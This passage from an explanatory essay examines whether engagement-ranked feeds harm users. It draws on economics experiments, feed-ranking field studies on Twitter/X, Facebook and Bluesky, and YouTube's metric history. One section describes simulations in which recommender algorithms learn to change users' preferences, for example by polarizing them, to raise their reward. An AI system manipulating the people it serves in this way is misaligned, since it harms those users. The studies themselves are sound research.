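Some of the evidence supports this. About 42% of the experiment's participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. If 31% of use comes from self-control problems, the other 69% has other causes. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or less than 30 cents per hour of overuse. Scaled up to the United States, the loss is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value people get from a single large platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The researchers stress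 that people can use a product more than they'd like and still benefit from it a great deal.

The two-selves model agrees. In the example above, a user who wants five items and views about 7.2 has a session that is 31% unwanted, yet still comes away with a net value of about 7.8 out of a possible 10. (This only illustrates the size, since the two models define self-control problems differently.)

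Setting a limit is also a choice, which is a problem for the defence. The same person may set a 30-minute limit on Monday evening and would happily scroll past it on Tuesday. If preferences are whatever people's behaviour reveals, this person has revealed two that conflict. To count the scrolling and ignore the limit, the defender needs a reason that doesn't come from behaviour. Participants also showed with money that they wanted to limit their use. When they weighed the bonus against a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to cut down.

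People's plans to cut down on screen time may not be wiser than their impulses. People make ambitious resolutions, especially when a survey has just asked about their ideal screen time, and some of those resolutions are silly. If the plans are wise, following them should leave people better off, and the experiment offers modest support for this. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better and felt less distracted. The limits had no significant effect on the index, and neither treatment significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both treatments did reduce complaints such as losing sleep over the phone or using it for longer than intended.

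The defence is stronger as an argument about total viewing than about ranking. Whether people would be worse off without YouTube depends on all the time they spend there, whereas a company testing a change to its ranking formula measures the extra minutes the change adds. In the two-selves model, the unwanted items come at the end of the session, after the user has had enough. People could therefore welcome most of their viewing but prefer to have skipped most of what the latest ranking change added, so evidence that they value their viewing overall doesn't show that they wanted the extra minutes.

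### Recommenders that gain from changing their users

In the cases so far, users' wants stay the same and the platform misreads them. But a recommender rewarded over a whole session or longer can also increase its reward by changing its users, for example by shifting them towards tastes that are easier to serve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this concern in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and several groups have since tested it in simulations.

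A recommender can learn to change what users want only if its recommendations affect their later preferences and the learning process gives it credit for the reward that follows. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training the system only on immediate reward can fail to prevent it from getting that credit.

In one of their tests, a program chooses repeatedly between two actions. One of them, "cooperate", loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. The researchers trained the program on present reward alone, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not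 changed. Copies that tended to cooperate were receiving points from their earlier choices when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them more often.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site. Users who see a type of article at the top become more interested in its topic. They also become more likely to return if they like the top article, and less likely if they don't. The recommender learns only to predict the next click. Adding the outer loop made recommenders' predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and interests moved further overall. Only fairly accurate recommenders showed this extra drift. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused less drift than those without it.

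The experiment shows that an outer loop can speed up drift without any change to the metric. It isn't evidence that drift occurs, because the researchers built drift into the news site. They also tried moving the recommenders between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

If a platform's ranker optimizes only for the next click, but its managers keep whichever version has the best retention, the platform also has an outer loop that rewards later effects. This loop is far slower than the simulated one, and Krueger and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

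Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a recommender designed to plan ahead. They say that a system exploits "user tampering" when it makes a recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This definition doesn't require the system to have any concept of manipulation or of a user.

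Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A moderate left-wing user starts with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% for a centrist one and 10% for a right-wing one. When such a user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on field research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarized.

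They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles to identify their politics. In the second quarter, it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more eager to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they liked, because it couldn't usefully shift their preferences.

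This can increase total clicks. In a hypothetical example, a user has a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing article and a 30% chance of clicking a left-wing one. Showing seven right-wing articles instead of seven left-wing ones loses 1.4 expected clicks. If seeing them raises the user's chance of clicking a left-wing article to 45%, that increase adds 2.25 expected clicks over the last 15 recommendations.

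Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for a third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. This mostly harmless strategy earned similar rewards, yet the algorithm kept settling on the polarizing one, which they find worrying. The result could also be reassuring, because if manipulation adds so little reward, a company that noticed it could forbid it without losing much.

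The third simulation, from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), measures how far users' preferences move from where they started. It represents each user's preferences as a direction that turns as the user adapts to what they expect the system to show them. The researchers compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained on engagement over a sequence of ten recommendations. They scored the items users chose by how well they matched the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

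| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the longer horizon gets the most engagement, but its users end up choosing things that have no value by the standard of their original preferences. The recommender trained on immediate engagement also shifts users' preferences, though less, so removing the incentive to change preferences doesn't stop a system from changing them by accident.

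The penalty in the last row works well but reduces engagement by about 30%. Because it applies to any large departure from the original or random-feed preferences, it would also penalize a recommender for introducing someone to a kind of music they come to love. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution, since nobody has a good definition of a harmful change in taste.

User feedback helps less with shifts in taste than with clickbait or overuse. People can report that they regret a wasted evening, but if their tastes have changed, they may be entirely satisfied with a feed that matches the new ones. In the two-loop scheme, the outer loop collects users' feedback after the inner loop has had time to change what they would say.

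None of these three studies shows the effect on a deployed platform. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate preferences in practice. They chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that this may not be true of real settings. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted compared with an industrial system. The simulations do show that standard learning algorithms will find and use this kind of incentive where it exists.

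The bonus experiment provides field evidence for one of the ingredients. It showed that people's use of social media now affects how much they use it later, and suggested that they don't guard against this. Participants predicted the bonus's lasting effect quite accurately, but when they knew the bonus was coming, they cut back beforehand only 12% as much as the economic model implies for people who act on such predictions. The experiment measured how much people used social media, not whether their taste in content changed. Experiments on feeds and political attitudes, covered in the next section, test more directly for changes in opinion.

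A company could test for the whole effect by randomly assigning users to a short-horizon or a long-horizon version of the same recommender for several months, then showing everyone the same neutral selection of items and comparing what the two groups choose. If the long-horizon group's tastes had shifted further, and towards items that bring in more engagement, that would be good evidence. YouTube's REINFORCE system would be a weak test, because its horizon was so short.

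### Do feeds make people more predictable?

A popular version of this concern is that feeds make people more predictable, because predictable people are easier to keep clicking. This is true up to a point, since a system that can identify a user's favorite item gets more engagement from that information if the user picks the item 90% of the time instead of 60%.

The simulations seem to support this, but mostly because of how the researchers set them up. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users behave less randomly in certain regions of preference space to demonstrate the incentive, and the long-horizon recommender steered users into one region. On Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, the recommender was scored on its accuracy, so more predictable users directly raised its score. Part of the change there also came from some types of users leaving, which makes the audience more uniform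 without making any particular person more predictable.

A real feed mostly isn't rewarded for predicting users accurately. Someone who reliably ignores every post is perfectly predictable but produces no engagement. A system that plans ahead can also benefit from broader tastes, as with the music service in the previous section that did better by playing an unknown song than by repeating a hit. Whether a feed gains more from broader or narrower tastes depends on the catalogue and on how people's tastes respond, and neither the simulations nor the bonus experiment measured this on a working platform.

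A platform gets better at predicting anyone it has observed for longer, even someone who hasn't changed, so better predictions over time wouldn't show that its feed had changed users either. To test for that, the platform would have to keep a holdout group on a randomly ordered feed, train equally good models on equal amounts of data from each group, and see whose choices are easier to predict on the same set of items.

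## What harms are documented, and how strong is the evidence?

Models and simulations show how engagement-based ranking could harm people, but researchers have to study real platforms to find out whether it does. Since 2020, they have randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to different feeds on Facebook, Instagram, X, Reddit and Bluesky.

The evidence gets weaker the further the supposed harm is from the feed. There is good evidence that engagement-based ranking on Twitter and Bluesky showed people more angry and divisive posts, and decent evidence that users don't especially want them. Results on political attitudes are mixed, and little is known about whether ranking harms users' health.

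### Angrier posts

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of each participant's Twitter feed. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, which were shown in random order.

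Someone who follows angry politicians will see angry tweets under almost any ranking. The chronological feed shows what a person gets from their choice of accounts alone, so the researchers could use it to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the user's choices.

The reported effects are in standard deviations. The last column of this table converts them into the chance that a random tweet from the engagement-based feed scores higher than a random tweet from the chronological one, assuming that scores follow bell curves. That chance would be 50% if the feeds were the same.

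| What participants rated | Effect of engagement ranking (SD) | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | 63% |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 | 57% |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 | 58% |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 | 53% |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | 45% |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | 52% |
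| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 | 45% |

Among political tweets, the effect on authors' anger was 0.75 standard deviations, or a 70% chance of a higher score. GPT-4 labelled the same tweets from their text alone and produced a similar pattern, so the effect probably isn't only due to partisans reading hostility into the tweets.

Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The study also covered only a short period. If people tweeting had already learned to write what the algorithm rewards, the chronological feed contained angrier tweets than it otherwise would have, and the comparison understates the algorithm's effect.

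A later experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, avoided some of these problems. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature*. Psychologist William Brady and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them chronologically. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked constructive posts higher and ranked toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly lower.

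The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The researchers wrote the algorithms themselves, so they knew exactly what each one rewarded, but their engagement ranker may differ from the ones large companies use. The engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, which is surprising because it was designed to maximize engagement.

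Facebook fits the pattern only partly. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta on an experiment that moved some users from the normal feed to a chronological one for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* reports the experiment, which covered 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

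*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook cut uncivil posts by 43%, from an average of about 3.2% of the feed. But it increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, the latter from about 2.6% of the feed. On Instagram, the chronological feed increased untrustworthy content by 22% and didn't reduce uncivil posts.

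Facebook's algorithm therefore seems to have promoted rudeness while suppressing unreliable sources, which is plausible for a formula that combines engagement with quality scores. The result on unreliable sources may not hold in normal times, because Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a critique in *Science*, shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the group that kept the normal feed.

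### Do people want these posts?

Overall, participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that tracked only time spent would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the political tweets.

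The researchers then built an alternative feed from participants' stated preferences. They had asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one (yes, no or indifferent). From roughly twenty tweets per person, they kept the ten with the most favorable answers, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based feed.

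The change in ranking also made feeds more one-sided. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, and most of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat's feed contains six hostile tweets, three aimed at each party. If she rejects the three aimed at Democrats, hostility falls by half, but the remaining three are all aimed at Republicans. The new ranking did not significantly change how readers felt about either party after reading.

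A system that relies on user feedback to correct its reward can miss attacks on people its users dislike, because users report what bothers them and these attacks often don't. Milli and colleagues' experiment may exaggerate the problem, since its pool held only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained any. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more content from their own side, but the researchers chose the tie-breaking rule, not the users.

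*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares feeds with users' general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, gave them a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and scored posts in each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds on the same values. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

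The proposed explanation in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) is that the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from likes and reposts, even though replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that suited the user, while replies often went to posts that conflicted with the user's values.

The weights Twitter published in 2023 show how this could happen, because a reply counted as much as 27 likes. Assuming those weights still applied in late 2024, replies would have contributed about two-thirds of the total score if all other interactions were likes, and about half if they were all reposts.

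The study was observational, so the researchers can't be sure that replies caused the mismatch. The mismatch was stronger for Democrats, and Ziv Epstein, the lead author, told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content overall. In that case, a recommender that drew on the whole platform would show Democrats many posts they disliked even if it ignored replies.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly supported the researchers' explanation. He wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that the company had since cut ragebait about tenfold by making that prediction count 15 times as much for posts by friends. The tenfold figure is his own, but if it's roughly right, one poorly chosen weight caused much of the problem and changing it fixed most of it.

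### Do feeds change political attitudes?

Reading an angry post can make someone feel worse briefly without changing what they think a month later. Most experiments that look for lasting effects measure affective polarization, meaning how much more people like their own party than the other. Participants usually rate how warmly they feel about each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

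The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant change in affective polarization, positions on issues or political knowledge among users given a chronological feed, even though that feed noticeably reduced their time on the platform. Participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time on it each day than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more than the average user, or about 21% less than the normal-feed group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79).

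Two related experiments on Facebook also left attitudes largely unchanged. One removed reshared posts, which cut the political news people saw by more than half and left them less informed about the news. The other showed people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, which supply about half of what the median user sees.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues got a different result by intervening more precisely in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension intercepted participants' X feeds, and a language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to opponents, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features made up about 11% of the average feed.

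The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one group, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%, and participants then felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did. In another group, the extension added such posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and participants felt 2.5 degrees colder.

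Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings about the other party took about three years to change by this much. But the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the real effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The two interventions also had nearly equal effects despite very different changes in exposure. This similarity may just reflect the imprecision of the estimates.

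The experiment shows that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents, but it doesn't show that engagement-based ranking has this effect. The hostile posts got no more engagement than milder political ones, although political posts in general got more than non-political ones. An engagement ranker might therefore promote hostile posts mostly because they are political.

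For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm X was using in 2023 by paying 4,965 active American users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off.

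People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and shifted to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of policy priorities and opinions about current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes. A small sample can't explain this, because about 3,760 people started on the algorithmic feed, compared with about 1,210 on the chronological one. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party identification.

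The most likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow different accounts. It showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organizations, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on. People who turn the algorithm off therefore still see many posts from accounts it led them to follow.

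Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that people who had chosen a chronological feed simply react differently to the algorithm. Nor can we conclude that optimizing for engagement caused the shift to the right, since a platform's owner may have other objectives. (An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.)

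If the explanation is right, trial-and-error correction may leave existing harm in place. An outer loop can change the reward function to prevent further harm, but this doesn't automatically undo what the previous reward function did to the user's circumstances.

The longest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to change desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. The alternatives included moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down, adding news from credible sources, and replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

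Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. All five estimates showed a decrease, but only two were statistically significant on their own. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

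The experiment doesn't show that the normal feed does damage, because adding credible news might reduce polarization even if the existing ranking had no effect on it. It is more informative about whether companies have to give up engagement to reduce social harm. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. If X's algorithm had been showing people the posts that kept them there longest, changing the feed should have reduced that time.

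### Why the experiments disagree

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm switched off | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD to the right; none on polarization |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved down | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
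| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts added | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Switching an algorithm off does not fully undo the effects of switching it on if people keep following the accounts it introduced. Every experiment that only switched the algorithm off found no effect on attitudes, and the participants on Facebook and Instagram had probably used ranked feeds for years.

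A chronological feed also changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but showed people more politics and more unreliable sources, changes whose effects on attitudes could cancel out. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election* argues that a chronological feed is a poor baseline, partly because it does nothing to limit people who post constantly. Moving only the most hostile posts isolates the effect of hostility much better.

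People can also change platforms. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that users with a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. An experiment that removes engagement-based ranking from one app may therefore just move people to another app that uses it.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Politics made up about 13.5% of Facebook feeds and 5% of Instagram feeds in the 2020 study, compared with 32% of the X posts that Piccardi and colleagues' participants viewed. People with hardly any political posts in their feeds weren't eligible for the X study. A change to political content can therefore affect more of what people see on X.

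Finally, some attitudes are harder to change than others. Americans have usually had years to decide how they feel about the two parties. Their views on a recent criminal investigation or a foreign president are newer, and those were the views that changed in the 2023 experiment on X.

The average results of these experiments support the conclusion that changing one person's feed has small effects on their politics over weeks or months, but I think the best reading would also look beyond the averages.

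*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists three common misperceptions, one of which is that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

### YouTube and the rabbit hole

In the late 2010s, many journalists and researchers suspected YouTube of radicalizing people. In their account, the recommender followed an ordinary political video with a slightly more extreme one because it held attention better, and repeating this over a few hundred videos turned the viewer into an extremist.

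Later studies mostly failed to find this. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that many were looking for such material. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own.

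These findings are strong evidence against the idea that recommendations routinely turn moderates into extremists, but weaker evidence that the recommender plays no part. The X experiment showed that an algorithm can change which accounts people follow, so a recommender may also influence which channels people subscribe to. A study that attributes every visit from a subscription to the user's own choice will miss cases in which the recommender introduced them to the channel. Researchers would need to know how each viewer first found the channel to identify these cases.

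An audit also measures the recommender only as it was when the audit was run. YouTube has changed its ranking repeatedly, so early critics may have been right about the system they saw even if a later audit finds a small effect. But nobody should cite their claims as a description of the current system.

### Mental health, juries and regulators

The ranking experiments found little evidence of an average effect on adults' mental health. Stray and colleagues found no average effect on well-being after up to six months, and Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues found short-lived effects on mood. When they moved hostile posts down the feed, participants reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference.

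Much of the public concern is about teenagers, and these experiments can't settle it. Stray, Piccardi, Milli and their colleagues enrolled only adults, and the average participant in the 2023 experiment on X was about 50. A teenager's feed is also likely to contain less politics and more content about appearance or popularity, which none of these researchers tried to change.

Even for adults, the average effect can be near zero while a small share of users are seriously harmed. Suppose a feed lowers the well-being of one user in a hundred by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. On a platform with a hundred million users, a million people would be badly affected. The average effect would be only 0.01 standard deviations, well under half the size of the polarization effect that Stray and colleagues could barely detect with more than 9,000 people.

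American juries heard cases about addictive design in 2026, and EU authorities issued findings on it. In a typical civil case, the jury decides whether a company's conduct probably contributed to a particular person's injuries, based on testimony and documents about that person and that company. A verdict against a platform can therefore be correct even if the average user is unharmed, and it doesn't establish how many others were hurt.

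Such cases also tend to concern the whole product. Infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications can all keep someone on an app, so a jury can find a design harmful without deciding how much the ranking formula contributed. A regulator may not need to establish an injury. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, including risks to minors. A company can break that rule by failing to take reasonable precautions, so a breach doesn't show how much harm occurred.

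### What experiments on individuals leave out

Like the platforms' launch tests, these experiments largely fail to measure how creators respond to ranking. If ranking has made politicians angrier, participants with a chronological feed see angrier politicians too.

To put this more exactly, let Y(f, w) be the outcome for a person with feed f in world w. The feed can be engagement-based (E) or chronological (C), and in each world the platform ranks nearly everyone's posts in one of these two ways. The full effect of engagement-based ranking is

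Y(E, E) − Y(C, C) = [Y(E, E) − Y(C, E)] + [Y(C, E) − Y(C, C)]

An experiment on individuals measures the first term in brackets. The second term is the effect on someone who has opted out of the algorithm but still reads posts written to rank well in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile posts make up 13% of a platform's engagement-based feed and 10% of its chronological feed, but would make up only 6% if the platform had never ranked by engagement. An experiment comparing the two feeds would measure a difference of 3 percentage points, while the full effect of engagement ranking would be 7.

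Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for everyone on a platform would have effects their experiment couldn't measure. They note that less polarized people share less polarizing content, and that journalists and politicians might change what they post if a platform rewarded constructive posts. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. However, platform-wide effects could also make engagement ranking less harmful compared with a chronological feed. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often, so a platform that switched everyone to one might soon fill up with people posting every ten minutes.

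To measure the second bracket, a company would have to randomize whole communities or countries that have little contact with each other, then wait for creators to adapt. Changing the metric across an entire platform also reaches creators, but without a control group it is hard to tell what would have happened anyway. Facebook's internal findings on the metric it introduced in 2018 have this weakness, but they are still valuable because they include how publishers and political parties responded.

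## What happened when platforms changed the metric?

YouTube and Facebook have each changed their ranking metrics for all users several times after noticing a problem. Each change is one pass through the outer loop, with people doing what Silver and Sutton would have an algorithm do.

Most of what outsiders know about YouTube's changes comes from the company's own statements. For Facebook, they also have internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. These include findings the company was unlikely to announce itself. But journalists chose which documents to quote, and may have favored alarming ones because they make better stories.

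### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

In 2011, YouTube optimized for clicks and views. Rachel Alves, a YouTube product manager, recalled viewers complaining about home pages full of sensational or off-putting videos, according to Social Media Today. YouTube illustrates the problem with a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of someone in a bedroom talking about it. If the fan clicks on four of these before finding the highlights, that produces five clicks instead of the one click it would take to find them immediately, so the worse experience scores five times as high.

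YouTube added watch time to the ranking of suggested videos in March 2012, and in October it announced the same change for search. The new measure counted time spent on the suggested video and on the videos people watched afterwards. In an August 2012 post, YouTube was open about its commercial reasons. Viewers watched 4 billion hours a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the site had a lot of room to grow. The post treated extra viewing as a sign that viewers were happier and as a source of more revenue for video creators. If extra viewing was good for viewers, creators and YouTube alike, there was no need to ask whose interests the metric served.

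Views fell by 20% at once, and YouTube accepted the loss. A launch test that judged changes by views would have rejected this one.

Reports differ on whether total viewing time rose or fell. YouTube wrote in August 2012 that it had risen immediately and kept rising. The technology site Softpedia reported that it had fallen along with views, although the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fell by 20%, that 17% rise in the average would leave total viewing time about 7% lower. Softpedia is a weak source, though, and it dates the decline in views from January, two months before the change to suggestions.

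YouTube reported better results over the longer term. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the company claimed that watch time then grew by 50% a year. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that growth came from the new metric. Cunningham and colleagues write that YouTube also reported a long-term gain in retention, but the post they cite contains no retention figure.

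Creators had started adapting by August. Some were making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish more of them, and others were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that they had misunderstood the metric.

### Satisfaction, and why YouTube overruled it

People can watch for a long time and wish they hadn't. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside YouTube also thought watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman said the company changed its recommender in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube now counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer rates the video four or five stars, and it predicts ratings for the many viewers it doesn't survey.

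YouTube has given two different reasons for this step. In its 2021 history, it described satisfaction as the remedy for watch time that people regret. In January 2019, it described the step as a response to misleading titles and a replacement for views, although watch time was supposed to have dealt with misleading titles in 2012. YouTube may have merged the two changes in the 2019 post. Or clickbait may have persisted after the 2012 change, since a misleading title still earns watch time if viewers stay for a few minutes before giving up. YouTube published no measured result for the 2016 change in either post, so we don't know how much it helped.

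Satisfaction surveys had a different kind of fault. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Goodrow, who had worked on the recommender for over a decade, points out that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube still doesn't want to recommend that video. Clicks and watch time had failed because they didn't accurately measure what viewers wanted. Here a survey may measure the viewer's satisfaction accurately, and better surveys wouldn't help because the company objects to the video being false.

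Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, gave Bergen and Shaw a similar example. Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos. People who watch such a channel mostly agree with it, so their feedback is very positive. Feedback can also be unfairly negative. In December 2018, large numbers of viewers pressed "dislike" on YouTube's own review of the year to protest against the company's policies.

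YouTube therefore brought in other judges. In January 2019, it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. The system works in three steps:

1. Outside evaluators assess a sample of videos using public guidelines. They consider whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Up to nine people judge each video, and doctors assess medical claims.
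2. YouTube trains classifiers to reproduce the evaluators' consensus and runs them on hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.
3. The recommender demotes whatever the classifiers label borderline. The video stays on the site, where people can still find it through search or a subscription.

Silver and Sutton would call these ratings human prejudgement, because the evaluators rate a video without knowing what happened to anyone who watched it. YouTube had an enormous amount of data on how viewers responded to videos, but it decided that this data wasn't enough for news, science and health.

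In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that the company had made over 30 changes of this sort. In the United States, watch time on such content from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70% between January and a four-week period in September and October.

This figure covers only one of the ways people reach a video. If unsubscribed recommendations had supplied 40% of borderline viewing (a hypothetical share) and nothing else changed, a 70% fall in that viewing would have reduced total borderline viewing by 28%. The figure also depends on YouTube's definition of borderline. If the company measures with the same classifiers it uses for demotion, conspiracy videos that the classifiers miss will be neither demoted nor counted. YouTube said in 2019 that it was exploring ways to let external researchers study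 its systems, but the 70% figure still comes from the company itself.

Meanwhile, YouTube was still looking for a better overall metric. Unnamed sources told Bergen and Shaw in April 2019 that it had introduced two in the previous two years. One was total time on the site, including time spent on comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was meant to reward videos that did more than keep people watching, although the company had not yet decided how to define quality. These metrics also influenced search, advertising and creators' pay.

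### Facebook tries to measure meaningful interaction

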